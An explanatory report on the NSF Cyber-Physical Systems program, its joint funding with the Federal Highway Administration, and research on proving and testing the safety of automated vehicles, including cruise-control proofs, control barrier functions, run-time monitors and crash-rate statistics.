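# The NSF Cyber-Physical Systems Program and Research on Automated Vehicle Safety

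## What is the Cyber-Physical Systems program, and how does the Department of Transportation take part?

The Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) program is a grant program of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US federal agency that funds basic research in science and engineering. NSF started it in 2008 to support university research on machines in which software controls a physical process. The program covers aircraft, power grids, medical devices, farm equipment and cars, and automated and connected vehicles have been one of its main applications. The Department of Transportation (DOT) has been a partner since 2014 through the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), its agency for roads, which has partly funded some projects.

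### Basic terms

A car that brakes by itself is an example of a cyber-physical system. A radar or camera measures the distance to whatever is ahead, software works out whether a collision is likely, and the brakes slow the car. Slowing changes the distance, which the sensor measures again a fraction of a second later, and the software makes a new decision. To tell whether the car will stop in time, a programmer has to know about tire grip, and a brake engineer has to know how long the software takes to respond. Dubey, Sokolsky and Wachter treat this two-way dependence between computation and the physical world as the field's defining feature in *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (NSF CPS) Program*, NSF's August 2025 slides for applicants.

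An automated driving system is hardware and software that together do all of the driving, not just the braking, at least under stated conditions, such as mapped city streets in good weather. A connected vehicle exchanges data by radio with other vehicles or with roadside equipment such as traffic signals. A vehicle can be automated or connected without being both, though much of the research that FHWA has supported assumes vehicles that are both.

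Engineers check such systems by verification and by testing. Verification means proving mathematically that a model of the system meets a stated requirement in every case the model allows. Suppose the self-braking car travels at speed *v*, its software reacts within *t* seconds, and its brakes slow it by at least *a* meters per second every second. It then stops within *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) meters. At 20 meters per second (about 45 miles per hour), with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 6 meters per second squared, the car stops within about 37 meters. The proof covers every stationary obstacle farther away than that, including ones nobody has thought of, but it does not apply on an icy road, where the brakes cannot slow the car that quickly.

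Testing means running the system in chosen situations, simulated or real, to see whether it fails. A test on ice would expose the bad assumption at once, but a hundred successful stops don't guarantee that the next one will succeed. Certification is a formal finding, by the maker or an outside body, that a product meets a required standard. It can be based on proofs, tests or both.

### The program's history and size

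Dubey and colleagues count 1,424 awards from the program between 2009 and 2025, worth about $855.98 million in total, or roughly $600,000 each. The total covers every application, with no separate figure for vehicles. There were fewer projects than awards because collaborating universities can hold separate awards for the same work. For example, a project on traffic that mixes human and automated drivers had two award numbers. Luo and Wang (2024) presented that project at an early stage in *Harmonious and Safe Coordination of Vehicles with Diverse Human / Machine Autonomy*.

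NSF's solicitation, or call for proposals, *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (2014) offered three sizes of grant. Breakthrough projects could request up to $500,000 over three years. Synergy projects, which had to combine disciplines, could request between $500,001 and $1 million over three to four years. Frontier projects, for problems that no set of smaller projects could solve, could request up to $7 million over four to five years. NSF expected to spend $35 million in all. By the time of *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (2024), the two smaller classes had become Small and Medium, with ceilings of $600,000 and $1.2 million, while the Frontier ceiling was still $7 million. The expected budget had fallen to $30.07 million, not adjusted for inflation.

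Safety was part of the program's purpose throughout. In 2014 NSF wrote that existing tools could not handle the full complexity of these systems. It asked researchers how to "rapidly verify and certify very large and complex CPS" and how to shrink the "test space" without giving up safety. For a car, the test space is every combination of speed, weather, road layout and behavior by other people on the road, which is far too many to test. The applications NSF especially welcomed included automation for vehicle and highway safety.

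By 2024, machine learning had made the question harder. An engineer can put a written braking rule into a model and reason about it, but a neural network that has learned to recognize pedestrians from examples contains no such rule. NSF now asked what verification means for systems that learn from experience. In 2014, it required experiments on an actual cyber-physical system only for projects longer than three years; by 2024, it required them for every Medium and Frontier project.

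### How the highway agency joined

FHWA funds early-stage, higher-risk research through its Exploratory Advanced Research (EAR) Program, and it began cooperating with NSF to align that program with CPS. NSF (2013) published a joint letter to researchers on January 2 of that year. Applicants for CPS grants could also send FHWA an addendum explaining how money from both agencies would help move the results toward use on highways. FHWA planned its own competition, with topics including truck platooning and new ways to test connected vehicles.

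However, NSF and FHWA would review proposals and make funding decisions separately, so a team could win one grant and lose the other. The letter's signatories therefore wanted the two work plans to be complementary but independent.

In March 2014, Keith Marzullo, then head of the NSF division for computer and network systems, announced the first CPS solicitation that NSF had issued with other agencies (Marzullo 2014, *NSF Expands Cyber-Physical Systems Program to Include DHS, DOT*). The Department of Homeland Security and FHWA both joined at that time. Any of the agencies could now fund a given proposal, and the agencies, not the applicant, decided which would do so. Each could still make awards under its own rules.

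By 2024 NSF handled nearly the whole process. An applicant who wanted to name DOT as the requested funder first had to speak to a program officer there and get permission. NSF panels then reviewed every proposal for intellectual merit and broader impacts, NSF's usual criteria, and against some criteria specific to the program. If FHWA chose to support a proposal that passed review, DOT transferred the money to NSF, which made the award. This arrangement puts scientific novelty first, so a project that reviewers thought routine would struggle to reach FHWA even if highway engineers would find it useful.

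FHWA required researchers to match at least 20 percent of its contribution, so $500,000 from FHWA would require a match of at least $100,000. Equipment, materials, data or labor could count toward the match. NSF otherwise prohibited voluntary cost sharing, and it left FHWA to manage the match. NSF also warned that partner agencies did not typically consider Frontier projects, which in practice limited FHWA's money to grants of $1.2 million or less.

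FHWA's research goals also changed. In 2014 it wanted affordable technology that could spread nationwide and keep working for 30 years or more, and ways to test connected vehicles and highways at larger scales. It suggested better simulations, real hardware wired into simulated traffic, links between small test sites, and trials on public roads. Old equipment was a large part of the difficulty, since the average private vehicle was more than ten years old and any new system would have to work among vehicles that lacked it. DOT's office for intelligent transportation systems, which took part through FHWA, added an interest in connected automated vehicles, which would supplement their own sensors with data from outside the vehicle.

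In 2024 FHWA asked for research focused on vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Its reason was that research on vehicle automation was moving into pilot deployments while conflicts between vehicles and these road users were growing. It singled out travelers with physical or cognitive difficulties and rural roads where little separates people from fast traffic.

Neither list covered how to decide whether a particular automated driving system is fit for public roads, which is outside FHWA's responsibilities. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets and enforces vehicle safety standards, and it is not a partner in either solicitation.

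### The seven joint projects

FHWA's publications name seven projects that it funded jointly with NSF. The table sorts them by the outcome each team emphasized most, which is a judgment call because nearly all the teams list safety as a benefit.

| Universities | Subject | Main aim | NSF program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona State and Ohio State | Coordinating automated and ordinary vehicles | Safety | Apparently CPS |
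| UC Berkeley | Traffic control, from single vehicles to a road network | Traffic flow | CPS |
| Florida | Joint control of signals and automated vehicles | Traffic flow | CPS |
| Texas and Washington | Intersections where vehicles reserve a time to cross | Traffic flow | Apparently CPS |
| Wisconsin | Drivers who distrust automation and step in | Traffic flow | Not stated by FHWA |
| Rutgers | Scooters, bicycles and pedestrians | Safety | Smart and Connected Communities |
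| Columbia | A live simulation of city streets | Traffic flow | CPS |

Five of the seven projects were mainly about traffic flow. Of the two that focused mainly on safety, only the Arizona State and Ohio State project dealt with automated vehicles. It developed ways to analyze and coordinate networks of self-driving and human-driven cars. *Transportation Systems Sector*, a project list on the CPS program's community website, CPS-VO, has a matching entry called "Collaborative Vehicular Systems." The list classes it as a Synergy project, which suggests it had a CPS award.

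In *Traffic Operating System for Smart Cities*, Arcak, Horowitz and colleagues at Berkeley set out to control traffic at three levels at once. They planned to steer demand across the network by giving travelers information, adjust signal timing and lanes on each road, and adjust each vehicle's speed and spacing. CPS-VO lists the project's dates as July 2017 to June 2020. FHWA's 2018 fact sheet, *Smart Vehicles, Smart Signals, Smart Cities*, also includes fewer collisions at intersections and less time spent looking for parking among the aims.

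The team's main demonstration was a platoon, a string of cars that hold short gaps under automatic control. When a light turns green, human drivers start one after another, each waiting for the car in front to move. If the cars start together, more of them can cross during the same green light. *Improving Urban Traffic Throughput with Vehicle Platooning* (2020) describes tests of a three-car platoon on a 2.45-kilometer stretch of public road in Arcadia, California, with eight intersections that broadcast their layout and signal timing. Footage shows the platoon at the front of the queue, setting off as soon as the light changes and crossing faster and closer together than the human-driven cars nearby. This is good evidence that the equipment worked on a real street, but three cars are too few to measure how much more traffic the street could carry.

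The Florida project tried to coordinate traffic signals with the paths of automated cars. It ran from September 2015 to August 2020, according to CPS-VO's *Traffic Signal Control with Connected and Autonomous Vehicles in the Traffic Stream*. Sensors detect approaching vehicles. The software then computes signal timings and an approach path for each automated car, and sends the results to the signal controller and the cars. Ordinary drivers receive no instructions, so the software has to allow for them. FHWA reports that the researchers ran two trials in 2017 at a closed-course intersection in Tallahassee, then began improving sensor accuracy and radio range.

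The published gains come from simulation. Pourmehrab, Elefteriadou and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing Signalized Intersections Performance under Conventional and Automated Vehicles Traffic*, cut average travel time by 38 to 52 percent compared with conventional signals that respond to detected traffic, at an intersection where demand stayed below capacity. Pourmehrab, Elefteriadou and Ranka (2020), in *Real-time Intersection Optimization for Signal Phasing, Timing, and Automated Vehicles' Trajectories*, allowed demand to exceed capacity and recomputed the plan whenever cars strayed from it. They treated scheduling as a minimum cost flow problem, a standard problem of routing items through a network at the lowest total cost. Travel time fell by 18 to 22 percent against their base case, and capacity rose by up to 12 percent. The two studies used different baselines, so the smaller reduction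 in travel time does not show that the later method is worse. The link between these papers and the joint award is inferred from their shared university and subject.

Researchers at Texas and Washington studied how to manage intersections when only some cars drive themselves. If every vehicle were automated, each could reserve a time to cross, and traffic signals would be unnecessary, but a single human driver can undo much of that benefit. The researchers proposed giving people reservations as well. A windshield display would tell drivers to speed up or slow down, and a phone or augmented-reality goggles would tell pedestrians and cyclists when to cross. FHWA's *EAR Program Compendium of Papers From Funded Research Projects* reports that the team developed the algorithms and tested them with human participants, but it gives no figures for delay or near misses. The word "Synergy" in the project's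 title again suggests a CPS award.

The Wisconsin researchers studied people who intervene when they should not. In an example from FHWA, a platoon of automated cars slows down, and an occupant in the middle thinks the car is not braking hard enough and brakes harder, setting off a chain reaction behind. The team began with a driving simulator and planned controlled field tests. A 2023 paper from the team links both high and low trust in automation to how people respond when the automation makes an error. The finding matters for safety as much as for traffic flow, although FHWA presents the project mostly as a way to keep traffic moving.

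Rutgers University won its $1.5 million grant from a different NSF program, Smart and Connected Communities, so its results are not CPS results. The project studied the safety of riders of electric scooters and bicycles and of the pedestrians around them. Injury records are limited because hospital emergency rooms began collecting searchable data on scooter injuries only after 2019. According to the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2024), Rutgers researchers have demonstrated a system that identifies different small vehicles in traffic-camera video, tracks their speed and paths in three dimensions, and accurately predicts near misses.

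Of the seven projects, only Columbia's has an FHWA fact sheet that names the CPS program as co-funder. FHWA's *Developing Future Traffic Management Systems Using Hybrid Twins* (2022) describes a simulation of part of New York City, with cameras and radio equipment in West Harlem. The simulation combines a physics-based traffic model with live sensor data and was meant to estimate traffic speed and density every five minutes. The finished system would also adjust signals and send warnings to pedestrians and others with connected devices. By late 2023 the team had published work on several parts of the system, including signal control and methods for hiding people's identities in street video. FHWA does not list a measured effect on crashes or congestion among the results.

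The Columbia award is also the latest joint project in the compendium, whose entries stop in late 2023, so any joint award under the 2024 rules would be missing. FHWA's fact sheets on the seven projects do not give the amounts it paid. The nearest available figure covers the whole EAR Program, which by June 2024 had awarded 108 projects with $100 million of FHWA money and $30 million in matching funds, according to FHWA's *EAR Program Research Results* (2024). That averages a little over $900,000 of FHWA money per project, but the total includes work on concrete, bridge sensors and travel surveys, so it is a poor guide to what the agency spent on CPS grants.

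### The program since 2025

CPS no longer has its own solicitation. NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering* (2025), numbered NSF 25-543 and posted on July 25, 2025, covers CPS along with other computing programs. CPS has absorbed Smart and Connected Communities, the source of the Rutgers grant. It now has one track for foundational research and another for research that starts from a community's needs. NSF's archived pages for the 2014 and 2024 solicitations both list NSF 25-543 as the latest version. The solicitation's target dates recur every year, and the next is February 4, 2027.

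The program no longer divides projects into size classes. A project can request at most $1 million over up to four years, compared with $7 million for a Frontier project, and Dubey and colleagues describe $150,000 to $250,000 a year as typical. The requirements of the earlier solicitations have also lapsed, including the rule that larger projects experiment on an actual system, although the program officers still urge applicants to test under realistic conditions. Verification is still a foundational topic, but applicants in that track must offer methods that other fields could reuse, so a proposal that is only about cars would not qualify.

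The budget is harder to follow than before. *Computer and Information Science and Engineering*, a funding notice from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, lists $280 million for the whole solicitation and no separate amount for CPS. FHWA was still on the program's list of existing partners in August 2025, but the slides do not give new terms for its share. The 20 percent match was in the solicitation that NSF replaced.

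Vehicle research continued through the change. CPS-VO's *Harmonious and Safe Coordination of Vehicles with Diverse Human / Machine Autonomy* lists award 2530297 at the University of Illinois at Chicago, for January 2025 to June 2026. This appears to be the project that Luo and Wang presented in 2024, when Luo was in Charlotte, North Carolina, now at a new university, since the title and lead researcher are the same. The researchers planned to model how people and cars at every level of automation behave on highways, and to design controllers whose safety could be verified. They planned to run the experiments with driving simulators and scaled-down vehicles.

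Another award addresses a question very close to the one NSF asked in 2014. CPS-VO's *Co-Simulation for Autonomous Vehicles Certification and Control (COSACC)* describes a project at North Carolina State University, scheduled to run from August 2025 to July 2028. According to the description, carmakers have put advanced driver-assistance systems on the road without standardized requirements for testing and certification. The researchers will take a subset of these systems through three stages: simulation alone, simulation combined with hardware, and a real vehicle. They want to know whether one round of verification and at most two rounds of testing can cover all three stages.

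The 2024 rules required every project to send someone to a two-day annual meeting, which people from government and industry also attended. King announced in *Important 2026 CPS PI Meeting Information* that the program would not hold the meeting in 2026 and would instead run a series of smaller events on the field's direction, with the first expected in the fall.

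## Can a self-driving car's behavior be proved safe?

Researchers have proved that a car in a mathematical model can always keep a safe distance from the car ahead, and they have extended one such proof to a highway with any number of cars. When a team put a controller with a similar guarantee on a full-size truck, the truck violated the safety requirement because it responded to commands more slowly than in the model. What a proof can offer is limited mainly by how closely the model matches the vehicle, and a close match is harder to achieve when the driving software learns from examples.

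### Hybrid systems

The stopping-distance formula for the self-braking car is a small proof that covers one car, one decision and a stationary obstacle. In traffic, the software makes new decisions many times a second, and the cars keep moving in between. Engineers call such a machine a hybrid system because it combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. The motion follows differential equations, in which speed is the rate of change of position and acceleration is the rate of change of speed. A decision is a sudden change, as when the software brakes and the acceleration switches from 1 to −4 meters per second squared.

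A proof that a self-driving car is safe relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that neither the software's decisions nor the car's motion can break. Checking every state individually is impossible because there are infinitely many positions and speeds. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) illustrates the idea with a deliberately oversimplified car whose software sets its speed directly. If the car is *p* meters from a wall and the software makes a decision at least every *T* seconds, choosing only speeds below *p*/*T* keeps the car from reaching the wall before the next decision. The same rule then applies to the shorter distance, so the car never hits the wall. At 10 meters, with a decision at least every half second, the software can choose any speed below 20 meters per second.

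The argument covers every controller that obeys the rule, so an engineer can rewrite the software without redoing the proof. It also covers unlimited time, while a simulation covers only the period simulated. But it assumes that the car can change speed instantly, which no real car can do. A more realistic model would make the invariant harder to find.

### A proof for adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed on an open road and slows the car to keep a gap when there is slower traffic ahead. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control: Hybrid, Distributed, and Now Formally Verified*, proved that a version of it prevents collisions. They began with two cars on a straight lane. The lead car may accelerate, coast or brake as it likes, within physical limits. The following car may always brake, and if it has stopped it may stay stopped. It may choose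 freely between braking and accelerating only if

gap > *v*²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*)

Here *v* is the follower's speed and *w* is the lead car's. Braking ability can differ between cars, so *b* is the weakest emergency braking that any car can be relied on to achieve, and *B* is the strongest. *A* is the greatest possible acceleration, and ε (epsilon) is the longest time a car can take to react. The table gives each part of the formula for a follower at 25 meters per second and a lead car at 20, with *b* = 6, *B* = 8 and *A* = 2 meters per second squared and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. These values are only an example, since the proof does not specify them.

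| Part of the formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *v*²/(2*b*) | Distance the follower needs to stop with weak brakes | 52.1 m |
| *w*²/(2*B*) | Distance the lead car needs to stop with strong brakes (subtracted) | 25.0 m |
| *A*ε²/2 + ε*v* | Distance the follower covers before reacting, if it is accelerating | 5.0 m |
| (*A*/*b*)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*) | Extra braking distance, because the follower has sped up | 1.7 m |

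The gap has to exceed 33.8 meters. The formula deliberately assumes the worst case, in which the lead car brakes as hard as any car can just as the follower starts to accelerate. If the follower takes a full second to react, the required gap rises to about 62 meters. Uncertainty about the brakes also increases the gap, which would shrink to about 25 meters if both cars could brake at exactly 6 meters per second squared.

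The invariant is that if both cars braked fully at any moment, the follower would stop behind the lead car. Loos and colleagues used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to show that no permitted decision breaks this condition. A theorem prover is software for building a mathematical proof and checking each step.

A proof for two cars does not cover a long line of them, because each driver or controller reacts a little after the one in front, and in some models those delays add up and cause a crash. The team gave every car an index so that one set of formulas could describe a lane with any number of cars, and proved that each car stays safely behind every car ahead of it, not just the one directly in front. The proof required a logic for systems without a fixed number of members. *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems*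 (2012), which sets out that logic in full, reports that no earlier formal verification technique could handle such systems. The lane proof uses the two-car proof as a component, so an engineer with a different cruise controller would have to redo only the two-car part.

The researchers added lane changes last. Seen from a single lane, a car that changes lanes appears or disappears, and a car that straddles two lanes counts as present in both. The model lets a car appear only if it would be safely behind the car ahead of it and safely ahead of the car behind it. This rule prevents a conflict when two cars merge at once, one ahead of a third car and one behind it. The third car would have to slow down to make room for the car ahead and speed up to make room for the car behind. Under the rule, neither may merge until the space is already there. The researchers then proved that there would be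 no collisions for any number of cars and lanes.

The theorem holds only if every car on the highway follows the rule, so it does not cover a human driver who tailgates. It also assumes that the lanes are straight, that a chosen acceleration takes effect at once, and that every car receives accurate information about the car ahead within the reaction time. Loos and colleagues left curved lanes and sensor inaccuracy to future work. Symbolaris' *Case Study: Verified Distributed Adaptive Cruise Control*, a web page about the project, presents the work as a step toward a driver's license test for robotic cars, though these assumptions make it an early one.

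It is also uncertain whether the CPS program funded the paper. The acknowledgement lists five NSF awards by number and one award from the Office of Naval Research. It describes one of the NSF awards only as a CAREER award, NSF's grant for early-career faculty, and names no program for the other four. It is similarly uncertain whether the CPS program funded a $1,499,883 award to Ohio State University for 2009 to 2013, listed by Grantome, a database of research grants. That award was meant to extend formal methods from limited, controlled settings to city traffic with mostly human drivers.

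### Control barrier functions

The cruise control proof establishes when a car may accelerate. Another method calculates the maximum safe acceleration at every moment. It uses a control barrier function, *h*, to define the safe set, which consists of all states where *h* ≥ 0. The controller is designed to keep the car within this set.

Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada (2014), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, started from a drivers' rule of thumb. The gap in meters should be at least half the speed in kilometers per hour, which is 1.8 times the speed in meters per second. So *h* = gap − 1.8 × speed. To keep *h* from dropping below zero, the controller limits how fast it can fall:

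d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

The engineer chooses the positive constant γ (gamma). The condition lets *h* fall quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero, so a car that starts with a positive *h* keeps a positive *h* forever. The 2014 paper applied a related limit to a function that grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set. The simpler condition above comes from the longer journal version, *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2017).

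Suppose a car travels at 25 meters per second, 50 meters behind a car traveling at 20, and γ is 0.5 per second. Then *h* = 50 − 1.8 × 25 = 5 meters, and the condition allows *h* to fall by at most 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 meters per second. The gap is closing at 5 meters per second, and an acceleration *a* changes 1.8 × speed at a rate of 1.8*a*, so *h* changes at a rate of −5 − 1.8*a*. The condition requires −5 − 1.8*a* ≥ −2.5, so *a* can be at most about −1.4 meters per second squared, which means the car has to brake at least gently.

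Many times a second, the controller then solves a small optimization problem to find, among the accelerations that satisfy the condition, the one closest to what the driver or planning software requested. In the example, it leaves a request to brake at 3 meters per second squared unchanged but replaces a request to speed up with gentle braking. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada set up the optimization a little differently, treating the desired speed as a goal that the controller gives up only when it conflicts with safety.

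Now suppose the lead car is stationary. The gap is closing at 25 meters per second, and the same calculation gives a required acceleration of −12.5 meters per second squared, which is harder braking than ordinary tires can provide. The guarantee fails, but the car would not necessarily crash. Braking at 8 meters per second squared would stop it in about 39 meters, though it would break the half-the-speed rule on the way.

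A real guarantee therefore needs a condition on the available braking as well. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada added one by requiring

gap ≥ 1.8*v* + (*v* − *w*)²/(2*c*)

where *c* is the hardest braking allowed. They set *c* at 0.3 times the acceleration of gravity, or about 2.9 meters per second squared, to keep the ride comfortable. For the car behind traffic moving at 20 meters per second, the required gap is 49.2 meters, so 50 meters is just enough. Behind a stationary car it is about 151 meters. Sensors that cannot see that far would force the car to drive more slowly or brake harder.

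The researchers simulated both versions with a car that started 100 meters behind a slower one. Without the braking condition, the car kept its distance but exceeded the comfort limit. Adding the condition made the car brake earlier and meet both requirements. Their formula assumed that the lead car held a constant speed, an assumption that Ames, Xu and colleagues later removed. They also applied the method to steering, keeping a simulated car within 0.9 meters of the center of a curved lane. They left open how to find a suitable function for systems in general and how to combine the cruise control and steering rules. Both papers credit the same three CPS awards.

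### Tests on model cars and a truck

Mehra, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive Cruise Control: Experimental Validation of Advanced Controllers on Scale-Model Cars*, implemented the first of these controllers in hardware, again under the three CPS awards. A one-fifth-scale car followed a one-eighth-scale car controlled by hand. Both were attached to booms, so they could only drive in a circle. The controller ran at 200 cycles per second. The published run lasts about 70 seconds, at speeds up to roughly 3.5 meters per second.

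The researchers describe the safety value *h* as "predominantly positive", which is weaker than what the theory guarantees. They attribute the differences from simulation to calibration errors and delayed sensor readings. The test showed that a small onboard computer could solve the optimization in time. However, it was a poor test of emergency braking because the follower had no separate brake and could slow down only through friction and drag.

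Barrier functions tolerate some error. If a disturbance pushes the car out of the safe set, *h* becomes negative, and the condition d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h* then requires *h* to rise, which brings the car back toward the set. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) studied this robustness with the same CPS funding. It was still unknown whether this robustness would be enough on a heavy vehicle.

In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) ran the first experiment with a barrier function on a full-size road vehicle. Another CPS award partly funded the work. They used a class-8 truck, the heaviest US category, without a trailer. It drove at 16 meters per second (about 36 miles per hour) while a person steered. The truck's computer received a recording of a car braking hard, as if by radio from a vehicle ahead, so every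 run presented the same emergency.

The safety controller had kept the required distance in simulation but consistently failed to do so on the truck. The truck's actual acceleration lagged behind the commanded one, a delay the model had left out, and the two differed by up to about 4 meters per second squared. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, had reported the same weakness in a detailed simulation, where the truck avoided a crash but lost its safety margin.

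Alan and colleagues responded by treating the lag as a disturbance of up to 4.5 meters per second squared and adding a margin that makes the truck brake sooner. They tried nine margin settings, with three runs each, and the truck kept the required distance in five of the nine. One of those five was hardly practical because the truck followed about 25 meters farther back than intended, twice the normal gap. With a better setting, it followed 4.7 meters farther back than intended, and *h* never fell below 0.35 meters.

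For that better setting, the proof guaranteed only that *h* would stay above −4.38 meters. The rule requires a gap of 2 meters when both vehicles have stopped, so this guarantee does not by itself exclude a collision. It also assumes a worst-case lag that the team measured on one truck, and worn brakes or a wet road might cause a longer one. The evidence that this controller is safe comes at least as much from the test runs as from the proof.

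### Learned controllers and faulty perception

A critic could accept all these proofs and still object that they leave out the hardest part of driving, because they assume the gap and the speeds are known. In a modern automated car, neural networks estimate those quantities from sensor data and may also choose the maneuver. If the network misses a stopped truck, a proof that the car brakes correctly for stopped trucks does not ensure that it will brake.

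One approach is to leave the network unproved and check its decisions while the car is driving. A method called ModelPlex turns a proved model into a run-time monitor, a test that software can apply to each decision before the car acts on it. The test doesn't depend on how the network reached the decision. For the simplified car near the wall, the monitor checks that the chosen speed is below *p*/*T*. If it isn't, a simple fallback controller takes over.

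The proof uses exact numbers, but the monitor runs on a computer that rounds them. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, a tool that solves this problem by generating machine code with its own proof of correctness. Many networks rank several possible actions, so overriding the network entirely can discard a safe alternative. A technique called shielding picks the highest-ranked action that passes the safety test, and engineers can use it during training as well as on the road.

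Monitors can also compare the car's measurements with the model's predictions. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends them to systems whose sensors only partly reveal their true state. But a fallback is certain to work only if the system can cancel the bad action before it has a physical effect. Software can discard an unsafe command before it reaches the brakes, but if a monitor first detects ice halfway through a stop, the car is already braking on it and the fallback may fail.

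Another reply is to verify the network in advance. Prebet and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, did this for a published highway-driving problem. Their study is not a CPS result, but it shows how far the method has come. They first proved a rule for two cars in one lane, with the automated car either in front or behind. The proof covers a trip of any length, while many tools for checking neural networks cover only a limited time. It also allows the reaction time and the braking force to vary within limits.

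The researchers then searched the states allowed by the proof for any in which a network would choose an action that the monitor would reject. If the search finds none, the network can drive safely without a monitor, within the limits of the model. The search found many unsafe choices by two networks trained in the simulator supplied with the problem, and the researchers characterized all of these choices.

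The researchers attribute much of the trouble to the simulator, which did not match the problem's written specification. They tried to fix the inconsistencies and still found unsafe behavior. The networks had learned to drive in a simulator that differed from the model in the proof, much as the truck's controller had been designed for brakes the truck did not have. The proof also covers only one other car on a straight lane, and it takes the positions and speeds as given.

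Engineers can account for perception error by applying the safety condition to the worst case, if they know how wrong a measurement can be. In the earlier example, if the measured gap of 50 meters could be off by 2 meters, the controller has to assume 48 meters. Then *h* drops from 5 to 3, and the car must brake at about 1.9 meters per second squared instead of 1.4. Alan and colleagues cite work by Dean and colleagues (2020) that develops barrier functions for learned perception with measurement error. This approach suits a camera that slightly misjudges distance, but it helps much less when the camera fails to detect a vehicle, because no small error bound covers that mistake.

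Researchers have used learning to find the barrier function, which would help with systems too complicated for a formula written by hand. Robey and colleagues (2020) learned such functions from expert demonstrations. Someone still has to check that the learned function meets the mathematical condition in every relevant state, because plausible candidates can fail. Alan and colleagues give the example of a pendulum balanced upright, where the safe set is an ellipse of angles and speeds. Leaving one term out of its formula produces another reasonable-looking ellipse that fails the condition. They could find this fault by hand because the system has only two variables. A function learned for a car in traffic would have many more, and checking it is a separate verification problem.

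## How can a self-driving system be tested without driving hundreds of millions of miles?

Researchers can learn more from each test in two ways. They can search a simulator for situations in which the car violates a requirement, or they can simulate dangerous events more often than they really occur and correct the crash rate afterward. Both methods depend on how well the simulator matches real driving. When a Berkeley-led team repeated simulated tests on a track with a real car, about five in eight of the simulated failures also occurred there.

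### Why test driving takes so long

Fatal crashes are rare, even with people at the wheel. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, started from the US rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its own rate was no higher. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, the run has to be so long that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of completing it without a death:

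*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3.0 / *F*

With a fatality rate *F* of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the required test distance *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That figure is a minimum because it assumes nobody dies. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers, rather than no worse, can take far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a true death rate 20 percent lower than that of human drivers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the difference.

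The US death rate has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts it at 1.10 for 2025, which gives 272 million miles. The newest figure, 1.02 for the first half of 2026, comes from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* and gives 294 million. The full-year rate is more comparable to RAND's, because the rate for the first half of 2025 was also lower than the rate for the whole year.

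Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a test that counts injuries produces a result sooner. The table applies the same formula to several outcomes. The rates for Waymo's cities come from Waymo, which runs the largest US driverless taxi service.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death, US, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death, Waymo's cities | 21 | 14 million |
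| Reported injury, US, 2013 | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Crash with any injury, Waymo's cities | 377 | 0.8 million |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The national rates are based on counts of people, while Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes and adjusts the any-injury rate for crashes that drivers never reported. But the differences between the death and injury rates are far too large to be explained by these details.

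### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation. This does not establish whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers, because the calculation requires that no deaths occur over that distance. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

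The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (roughly 183 instead of about 1,024), and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (3 instead of 58). Chance can't plausibly explain differences that large. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) already had enough data at 56.7 million miles to draw statistical conclusions about serious injuries.

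A company's analysis of its own cars needs an outside check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would not, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (*Rise of the machines*, 2026) read the crash descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. The difference in that rate varied by city, from 76 percent lower in Phoenix to 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Injury crashes were 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because those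 companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

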